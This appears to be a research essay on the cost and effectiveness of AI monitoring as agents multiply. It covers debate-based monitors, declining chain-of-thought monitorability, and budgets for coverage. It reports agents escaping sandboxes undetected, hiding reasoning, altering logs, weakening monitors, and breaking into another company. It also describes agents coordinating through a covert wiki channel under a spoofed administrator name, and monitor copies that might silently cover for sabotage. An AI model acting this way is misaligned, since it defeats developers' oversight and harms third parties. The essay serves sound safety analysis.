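The best method depended on the model. For GPT-5, reading the agent's trajectory directly was enough. GPT-4o's AUC, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose by 0.31 with blind debate, in which models argue over the agent's conduct and the judge reads their arguments but not the trajectory. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the three, gained less from every method. The elaborate methods therefore helped most with the model of intermediate ability, which could use the arguments and still needed them.

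Debate is cheap with today's small models. If two copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 each read a 90,000-token record and wrote 1,500 tokens of argument for a third copy to judge, the debate would cost about 2 cents in total, while one reading by Claude Sonnet 5.5 would cost 18.5 cents. It is unclear whether Haiku 5.5 would gain as much from debate as GPT-4o did or as little as GPT-4o-mini did. Haiku 5.5 is much newer than both, but so are the agents it would have to monitor. If the threshold for benefiting from debate depends on a monitor's ability relative to its agent's, small models will not pass it by improving only as fast as the agents do.

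Extra context sometimes made monitors worse. On tasks that tested for reward hacking, the agent's reasoning could mislead the judge, and blind debate gave the best average across all five models. This fits Anthropic's finding that its monitor flagged far more of Claude Mythos 5's actions without access to the model's reasoning.

General ability has long mattered in a monitor. In early 2025, filters that companies sold to detect misuse did worse than general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 that were given only a one-line request to classify a prompt as harmful or benign. Some filters flagged harmless requests that used the format of a known attack and missed dangerous questions in plain language. Those filters are now old, and Belenky and colleagues later trained a tiny reward-hacking detector that beat GPT-5.4 on the kind of case it was trained to detect. Specialised monitors still seem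 weakest on misconduct that is new to them.

A developer can also narrow the gap between monitor and agent by changing the agent. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor because it writes down more of its thinking. The smaller model used more computation overall. At list prices, a model that costs a quarter as much per token loses its price advantage once it needs four times as many tokens. Developers can more easily afford the extra computation as prices fall, so cheap inference can improve oversight even if they spend none of the savings on monitors.

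The economist Korok Ray concluded in December 2025 that the best supervisors should oversee the best workers. One reason is that a capable agent can do more damage when its monitor misses a harmful action. Suppose a strong monitor catches 90 percent of harmful actions and a weak one catches 60 percent. A capable agent could do $1 million of damage and a less capable one $10,000. If the strong monitor watches the capable agent, the expected loss from one harmful action by each agent is $104,000. If the monitors are swapped, it is $401,000. The difference would be larger if the weak monitor did worse against the capable agent, as it probably would.

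That advice conflicts with using a cheap model to watch an expensive agent, which is the arrangement with the lowest overhead. The advice matters most for agents with access to something valuable. An agent that sorts files in an isolated folder can do little damage, so a weak monitor may be enough even if the agent is very capable.

### Agents that reveal less

A monitor of fixed ability can become less effective if agents give it less information. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might weaken. UK AISI has since used its tests of unreleased models to track the properties that make agents monitorable. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

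凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that UK AISI used mathematics problems to measure how much a model can work out without writing its reasoning down. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would see little of this work.

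UK AISI also measured how well models can leave specified content out of their reasoning when told to. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring for safety. Recent models do better, though they still struggle to keep the content out over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models omit content without being told to.

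In another test, models tried to escape a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm. The figure was below 15 percent for earlier models and 32 percent for the newest model tested, which UK AISI identifies only by the code name Derwent.

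The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so successful, undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all its runs. The model was an unreleased version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly every attempt that required the most complex actions, so a stronger sandbox can make escape attempts easier to detect by forcing an agent to act more conspicuously.

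Test awareness is a further problem, because developers estimate a monitor's recall largely from tests. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching. In 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal activity linking test awareness to a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes behaviour. Without that information, a developer cannot tell whether its tests make an agent look safer than it is, or by how much.

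凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon less monitorable than its predecessors, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning markedly harder to monitor. OpenAI's agents also tried to alter their own logs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. These attempts were visible in the agents' reasoning, and METR found no evidence that models had successfully tampered with their reasoning.

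The decline may continue as models grow. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces it to ordinary parts of development. Models that predict text better after initial training can do more without written reasoning, as can models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that together they point towards models that are harder to monitor.

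If agents' reasoning becomes less informative, cheap monitors will probably be affected the most. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, extra computation helped a weak monitor more when it could read the agent's reasoning, so each extra dollar spent on a weak monitor will improve it less if that reasoning reveals less.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its final output. The method uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three models the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, for example by compressing their reasoning. Because these models were built for the experiment, the results do not show whether the gains would survive the training that makes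 frontier models more capable.

Another possible consolation is that models may misbehave less often. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests that they may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. The harm that gets through depends on both:

undetected cases = cases × (1 − recall)

If an agent misbehaves 100 times a year and the monitor catches 90 percent of cases, 10 go undetected. If a newer agent misbehaves half as often but the monitor catches only 70 percent, 15 go undetected. The newer agent would have to misbehave only a third as often to bring that number back down to 10. The developer would also have fewer detected cases to learn from.

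UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misconduct that is hard to hide or that takes long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, or could change suddenly as models grow.

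METR examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

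The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change.

If risk is low mainly because models have limited ability, each better model gives less reason to think it will stay low. The Risk Report covered models up to July. UK AISI's results include newer ones such as Mythos 5.2, which escaped the weakest sandbox undetected at least three times as often per attempt as earlier models did. Anthropic's monitoring would have to improve at about the time its agents become harder to monitor.

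### Trust against ability

A stronger monitor would recognise more sabotage attempts, but the developer may have less reason to trust it. A weak model probably couldn't carry out a plan against its developers even if it had one, and its failures are mostly plain mistakes. A monitor as capable as the agent, which might even be the same model, might fully understand a sabotage attempt and not report it.

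Averaging over all cases makes this danger look smaller than it is. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a developer's training has produced a model that works against the developer, and copies of that model serve as both agent and monitor. The monitor then has a 98 percent chance of being honest. But if the agent is deliberately sabotaging its work, the training has gone wrong, and it has probably affected the monitor in the same way, so the monitor would probably fail when the developer most needs it.

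The table compares the options using invented recall figures, on the assumption that the strong monitor is a copy of the agent and reports nothing in cases of sabotage.

| Monitor | Recall on honest mistakes | Recall on deliberate sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, trusted | 50% | 30% |
| Strong, copy of the agent | 90% | 0% |
| Both, with an alarm from either | 95% | 30% |

The 95 percent figure assumes that the monitors' errors are independent, and shared errors would lower it. At the prices used earlier, adding Haiku 5.5 to a full reading by Fable 5.2 raises the cost from 74 to about 75 cents, so a developer that already pays for the strong monitor has little reason to leave out the weak one. Dropping the strong monitor instead would save 74 cents but lose most of the recall on mistakes. Self-assessment has the same weakness as the strong monitor in the table, although it also improves as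 the watched model improves.

In a cascade, a weak monitor clears most cases and a strong one decides the rest, so sabotage has to get past only one of them. The weak monitor may not be capable enough to detect it, or the strong one may dismiss the weak one's alarm. The developer can reduce this danger by letting the strong monitor add alarms but not cancel them, though people will then have more false alarms to review.

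Developers have settled on different compromises. In March, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, to watch its coding agents. In July, Anthropic was using Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, although it already had the more capable Mythos 5. An older model has a longer record of use, and a fault that first appeared in the new model's training would not affect it. But models from one developer share much of their data and methods, so an older model is not fully independent of the new one. A model from another company would be more independent, but the developer might have to show a competitor its most sensitive work.

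Outsiders could help establish which monitors deserve trust. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and propose that independent evaluators work inside the companies. The evaluators would test separately whether monitors cover all internal use, whether they would detect a model operating outside its developer's control, and whether they are trustworthy. The first pilot is with OpenAI.

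A monitor's trustworthiness is harder to test than its coverage or ability. Evaluators can check coverage by comparing the monitor's logs with a full list of agents, and ability by staging misconduct. A monitor that would stay silent only about real misconduct by another copy of itself could pass both tests, especially if it recognised the staged cases as tests.

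## Whether monitoring keeps pace as deployed systems multiply

Even a capable, trustworthy monitor is of limited use if the developer can run it on only a fraction of its agents' activity. That activity is growing quickly, so a budget that pays for monitoring all of it this year may fall well short next year.

### Fixed shares and fixed sums

As in the overhead formula, the monitor's bill is c × k × m × T: its coverage, the tokens it processes per token covered, its price per token and the tokens that the agents process in a year. A developer with B dollars to spend on monitoring can therefore afford a coverage of

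c = B / (k × m × T)

or 100 percent, if the result is higher than that.

A developer might set its monitoring budget as a share, f, of what it spends on agents. If the agents cost w dollars per token, then B = f × w × T and

c = f / (k × m / w)

If a developer spends a fixed percentage of its agents' bill on monitoring, the share of their activity it can cover doesn't depend on how many tokens they process. Claude Haiku 5.5 can read a Claude Fable 5.2 agent's record for about 0.9 percent of the agent's bill, so spending 0.45 percent covers half of the activity, whether the developer runs a thousand agents or a million. That share changes only if the ratio of the two models' prices changes or the monitor has to process more text for each token it covers.

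If the budget is a fixed sum, coverage depends on whether the monitor's price falls faster than activity grows. With k unchanged,

new coverage / old coverage = fall in monitor price / growth in activity

Suppose that activity grows 20-fold in a year while the price of running the monitor falls 13-fold, the rate Epoch AI estimates for a fixed level of ability. With a fixed monitoring budget, coverage drops to 13/20, or 65 percent, of its original level. At the same rates, it falls to 42 percent after two years and 27 percent after three.

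Now suppose that the agents improve so much that the old monitor no longer detects what they do wrong, and that a good enough replacement costs as much per token as the old one did. Coverage drops to 5 percent of its original level after one year and 0.25 percent after two. To avoid any drop, the developer would have to increase its budget 20-fold each year, compared with 54 percent if it could keep the old monitor.

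### How fast activity is growing

The 20-fold figure is invented, but there is some evidence about actual growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the raw computing power of its AI chips grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *AI chips* explains that the capacity estimate also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Both matter a great deal for agents, which repeatedly process long records.

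Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a developer's monitoring budget grew at that rate, its coverage would change as follows.

| Monitoring budget | Monitor's price | Coverage if activity grows 4.6-fold | Coverage if activity grows 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | Falls 13-fold | 283% of old level | 65% |
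| Fixed sum | Stays the same | 22% | 5% |
| Grows 4-fold | Falls 13-fold | 1,130% | 260% |
| Grows 4-fold | Stays the same | 87% | 20% |

Where the figure is above 100 percent, a developer that already reads everything could keep doing so and have money left over. The monitor's price matters more here than budget growth. A developer that can keep using an old monitor does well in most of the table, while one that must keep upgrading at a constant price loses coverage even if its budget quadruples.

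The 4.6-fold estimate probably understates how many more agents the world could run. It compares only hardware, and the model improvements that make monitors cheaper also let each chip run more agents. Suppose the 13-fold price fall combines a factor of 10 from models needing less computation with a factor of 1.3 from cheaper hardware and competition. If agents also need a tenth of the computation, capacity for them grows 4.6 × 10 = 46-fold. A fixed budget buys 13 times as much monitoring, so coverage drops to 13/46, or 28 percent, of its starting level. The factor of 10 cancels out because it applies to both monitors and agents, leaving 1.3/4.6.

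Therefore, if developers use the whole saving from more efficient models to run more agents, a fixed monitoring budget won't cover a larger share of them. In practice, developers use much of the saving to make agents more capable, so the number of agents probably grows more slowly. But more capable agents may need more capable monitors, which again raises the problem of upgrading monitors without spending more.

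Use has also recently grown much faster than capacity at at least one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June, the company's research agents ran for less time in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000.

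Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a chart in which the median researcher's daily use rises from about $50 in April to $150 in June and $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, some of the increase may reflect a more expensive model, and token use may have grown less than 12-fold.

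If tokens did grow 12-fold, a fixed monitoring budget that just covered the median researcher's agents in April would have covered 8 percent of their activity in late August. It would have covered about 22 percent if the monitor's price had fallen at Epoch's annual rate over those months.

Epoch AI finds that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling roughly every month. At that rate, spending would grow 4,096-fold in a year, far more than the growth in chips could support, so it has to slow down. But even a few months of such growth can leave a monitoring budget far behind if the company revises it only once a year.

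A shortage of chips could slow both agents and monitors. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that a shortage is probably near if current trends continue, particularly in the capacity to process the long records that agents work with, and that it would raise the price of access to top models. A monitor that reads whole records needs the same capacity. If the prices of running agents and monitors rise together, a developer that spends a fixed share of its AI budget on monitoring keeps its coverage, but one that spends a fixed sum can buy less monitoring. A shortage would probably affect small monitors less, since Epoch expects small models to keep improving quickly.

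### A 20 percent overhead at OpenAI

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the new system's overhead at roughly 20 percent of the inference it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between workloads.

The system uses probes to score every token, then a series of automated investigators to examine possible problems, each using more computation than the last. OpenAI requires this for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

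An overhead of 20 percent is far more than the roughly 1 percent that Anthropic's classifier cascade adds, or the 0.9 percent for one reading by Haiku 5.5. The probes use almost no computation, so the investigators must account for most of the overhead. For example, if the probes escalated 2 percent of activity and each investigation used ten times as much computation as the activity it examined, the overhead would be 0.02 × 10 = 20 percent. The monitored work includes hacking tests, which probably raise many suspicions, and OpenAI had just had a serious incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that a spokesperson linked the overhead to internal research, so the figure is weak evidence of the overhead for monitoring customers' agents.

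At a 20 percent overhead, monitoring the median researcher's agents would cost about $120 a day, and monitoring the agents of a user who spends $7,000 a day would cost $1,400. OpenAI can evidently afford this. The overhead also depends on how thoroughly the company chooses to investigate, so it could quickly lower the figure by escalating less.

When chips or electricity are scarce, monitoring leaves less capacity for running agents. Artificial Analysis' *All articles* describes a benchmark that replays real coding agents' work on a computing system to measure how many agents it can support per megawatt. If monitors draw on the same power and add 20 percent to the computation, a site that could run 1,200 agents without monitoring can run 1,000 with it.

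### Agents that act together

The growth model treats each agent's work as separate, but agents can also cause harm together. One agent might copy customer records to a shared folder and call the copy a backup. Another, which has internet access, might then upload the folder to an outside server as part of a routine transfer. A monitor that reads only one agent's log may find nothing wrong.

The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Each of n agents can pair with n − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice, so there are

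n × (n − 1) / 2

pairs. Ten agents make 45, a hundred make 4,950 and a thousand make 499,500. Larger groups are more numerous still. Ten agents can form 1,013 different groups of two or more.

Suppose each of 100 agents leaves a 90,000-token record. Haiku 5.5 can read all the records separately for 90 cents. If it reads every pair of records together, each prompt is 180,000 tokens long, and Anthropic charges a higher price for long prompts. Each pair then costs 9 cents, for a total of about $445, while the agents themselves cost $104. Without the surcharge, the total would still be $89.

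A developer would rarely need to do this, because most agents cannot affect most others. If each agent exchanges messages or files with at most d others, n agents have at most n × d / 2 links, so the number of links grows no faster than the number of agents. For example, 100 agents with five contacts each have 250 links. If one agent directs the other 99, and those 99 never contact one another, there are 99 links.

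Coding agents often work in small, separate groups. Suppose 1,000 researchers at a company each run four agents that can affect only one another. Each group has six pairs, so the company has 6,000 pairs to consider. If all 4,000 agents could affect one another, it would have almost 8 million.

Agents can also create links that nobody planned, which a chart of the intended connections would miss. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. Some edited under a name that looked like an administrator's but contained a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one.

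Once a developer knows about a shared channel, it can monitor that channel, and the work grows with the number of messages instead of the number of pairs of systems. Finding the channel is the difficult part. Blocking internet access by default helps because it removes many possible links and makes any attempt to create one conspicuous.

The monitor could also summarise each record and then read all the summaries together. With 900-token summaries, this would cost about 95 cents for 100 agents using Haiku 5.5, only slightly more than reading the records separately. But a summary could omit an innocent-looking detail that connects two agents. Summaries would probably work better if they listed every file, account and outside address the agent touched, even those that didn't seem suspicious.

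These methods still miss agents that coordinate without exchanging anything. Copies of one model that receive similar instructions may independently make the same harmful choice, and each may be able to predict what the others will do. Only comparing their behaviour would reveal the pattern.

### Reasons to expect oversight to keep up

OpenAI, the most prominent optimist, expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. It argues in *Pacing model development* that this will let monitoring, alignment and security measures scale with models' capability.

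The growth model supports part of this. More agents usually mean more revenue or more research, so a developer that can pay for the agents can normally pay another few percent to monitor them. Its monitoring budget then grows with activity, so having more agents doesn't make monitoring harder to afford. Better engineering can also reduce the share of spending that monitoring needs. Anthropic, for example, made its classifiers about 40 times cheaper. Very large volumes of text are already manageable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts.

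Progress in AI could improve monitors as well as agents. A developer can use a new model to invent test cases for a monitor, look for gaps in it and investigate alerts that would otherwise wait for a person. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety or alignment. If skilled labour is most of the cost of better monitoring, automated researchers would lower that cost at about the same time as they increased the number of agents.

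This argument is strongest for misconduct that is easy to recognise, such as deleting files without permission, because the price of detecting it should continue to fall. It is weaker for sabotage by the most capable agents, because detecting it may require a monitor of similar ability.

### Reasons to expect it to fall behind

Three weeks after describing its new monitoring system, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace" and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. This is compatible with the company's earlier expectation about what models will make possible, since OpenAI was only warning against relying on it. But it shows that a developer with a large monitoring budget considers it an open question whether safety work will keep up.

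Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are much more pessimistic. They describe groups of agents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 that coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. According to their account, new groups formed after earlier ones had been wiped out. They also emphasise how long the full story took to become public.

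Monitoring could fall behind even if tokens become very cheap. Suppose that activity grows 20-fold, that the developer has to upgrade its monitor and so pays the same price per token as before, and that k doubles because the monitor has to compare agents as well as read their records. With a fixed budget, coverage drops to 1/40, or 2.5 percent, of its old level. Quadrupling the budget raises it only to 10 percent. Even with full coverage, the monitor may catch less than before if the agents' records reveal less.

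Alerts that need a quick human decision are another difficulty. When OpenAI's system identifies a probable violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If such an alert came once a week and alerts grew in proportion to activity, a 20-fold increase in activity would bring almost three a day. OpenAI would then have to reduce false alarms, put more people on call or accept more interruptions.

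The disagreement depends mainly on two open questions: how quickly monitors have to improve, and whether developers will raise their monitoring budgets before something goes wrong. The evidence from 2026 favours the pessimists on the second question. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and its largest training runs, and did not cover every training run or use of tools. It extended its coverage only after the incident, and had to pause some of its most important training to do so. According to monika_j and Hobbhahn, AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents inside AI companies, so there may be little other oversight where monitoring is missing.

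### The temptation to spend less

A company whose monitoring adds 20 percent to its agents' compute use could run about 19 percent more agents on the same chips by cutting that overhead to 1 percent. That is a considerable advantage when competitors are trying to build similar products or automate their own research. Customers would also have trouble noticing the change, since they see what an agent produces but rarely how its developer monitors it.

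*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* observes that in nearly all recent work on AI control, researchers look for protections that cost developers little and barely slow them down, because they assume developers will accept only limited precautions. This makes developers more likely to adopt the methods, but it may also draw attention away from expensive checks that would catch more.

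Incidents are costly too, which gives developers some reason to monitor. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimated that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million. If incidents became 20 times as frequent and the price of computing for each investigation fell 13-fold, the total would be about $6 million to $23 million. For comparison, Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion on computing per quarter.

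Delay probably costs a developer more than monitoring does. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the new safeguards. But if monitoring adds 20 percent to computing use, it takes up a sixth of the available computing, equivalent to about 61 days a year. To save as much computing time as it uses, monitoring would have to prevent more than four complete two-week stoppages a year.

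That comparison is crude, because OpenAI's pause did not stop all its work and monitoring has other benefits. But it shows why a company that considers only its own losses might spend too little on monitoring. Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in even though it had no say over how OpenAI monitored its agents. When outsiders bear much of the harm, developers have less reason to prevent it than society does.

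Restricting a single model can also shift activity to other models. On August 7, OpenAI tightened security for Astra after early evidence that its hacking ability might be critical. In the following week, computing for reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, while computing for other models rose by 17.2 percent. OpenAI calculates that this rise offset about 85 percent of the decline. By these figures, total use fell by only about 2 percent.

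OpenAI's monitoring requirement also applied to training with Sol-level models, so much of the displaced work was presumably still monitored. A company that monitored only its newest model would have missed that work. For the same reason, a monitoring budget based on the cost of the most expensive agents may be too small once staff switch to cheaper ones.

Customers who run large groups of agents face similar choices on a smaller scale. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that Steinberger, who created the agent software OpenClaw, ran 100 agents for about $13,000 each a month, or about $3,000 each with optimisation. Monitoring with a 1 percent overhead would add $13,000 to the $1.3 million total. If optimisation made the agents cheaper without reducing the text the monitor had to read, the same $13,000 would be 4.3 percent of the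 new $300,000 bill. Customers who reduce the cost of their agents may therefore find monitoring relatively more expensive.

### Models that no provider watches

A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use it. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, and *We Have No Plan* warns that people may deploy powerful ones without even the basic precautions that the leading companies take.

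A business that uses an open-weight model for ordinary work may monitor it well, even with probes. Someone who uses the model to attack others has no reason to pay for a monitor, however cheap it is. As inference prices fall, this user can run more agents without any added oversight.

If a fifth of all agent activity runs on unmonitored open-weight models and developers monitor everything else, overall coverage is 80 percent. But the unmonitored fifth probably contains a disproportionate share of deliberate misuse, since people who expect a provider to stop them have a reason to switch to those models.

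Open-weight models acquire dangerous abilities fairly soon after closed models do. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trails the best closed models in cybersecurity by six to seven months. Developers and governments can use that time to find out what a new ability makes possible and to protect likely targets. Once open-weight models have the ability, much of the monitoring has to take place on the systems under attack, and their owners have to pay for it.

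### Rules that could set a minimum

A common requirement would reduce the advantage a company gains by monitoring less than its competitors. The United States took a first step in September 2026 with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

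The effect on monitoring will depend on what the standards measure. A minimum level of spending would be easy to check, but a company could meet it with an inefficient monitor. A minimum level of coverage would require more monitoring as a company ran more agents, but the company could meet it with a monitor that reads everything and detects few problems. A better standard would probably measure both coverage and the share of test cases the monitor catches when outsiders plant them, and would apply to training and evaluations as well as finished products.

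In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Such a wait would give monitoring some time to catch up. If the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, it drops by about 34 percent in 60 days and 47 percent in 90. Developers could also use the time to test whether their existing monitors recognise the new model's mistakes, which is probably worth more than the saving.

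To judge whether oversight is keeping pace, regulators and auditors would need better data on how many tokens a company's agents process, what share its monitors read and how both have changed. OpenAI's figures on agent use are a start, and the company favours requiring developers to track publicly how far they have automated AI research. Figures on agent activity would be much more informative if published with the share that monitors read.

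### The cost of checking from outside

Independent assessors need their own computing power to examine a large company's agents. In October 2026 METR, which reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report, asked for about 400 million input tokens a minute for outside assessment. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists what METR wants to investigate: companies' internal incidents, whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment, whether internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is accelerating research.

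At 400 million tokens a minute, METR could read about 4,400 records of 90,000 tokens every minute, or 6.4 million a day. The cost depends almost entirely on which model reads them.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Cost per minute | Cost per year of continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $40 | $21 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $3,200 | $1.7 billion |

METR would probably not use the full rate around the clock, and caching could reduce the bill considerably. Still, $1.7 billion a year is far more than a charity could afford. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which would pay for about 15 days of continuous reading by Fable 5.2 at list price. For a company that spends almost $40 billion a year on computing, $1.7 billion is about 4 percent of that spending, and providing the tokens would cost it less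 than the list price.

Some outside checks need much less computation. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. The work this takes depends on how complicated the monitoring system is, and hardly at all on how many agents it watches. But searching for rare misconduct that the monitors missed means reading more as the agents' activity grows.

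Companies have supplied METR with tokens and access, and METR accepts no payment for its assessments. Anthropic has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its results. But an assessor that depends on a company for computation is in a weak position, because the company could reduce the supply after an unwelcome finding. A law or a contract could guarantee a minimum amount. Cheaper models could also reduce this dependence. METR could pay for a year of reading by Haiku 5.5 from its own funds, though this would help only if Haiku is capable enough to recognise what the company's own monitors missed.
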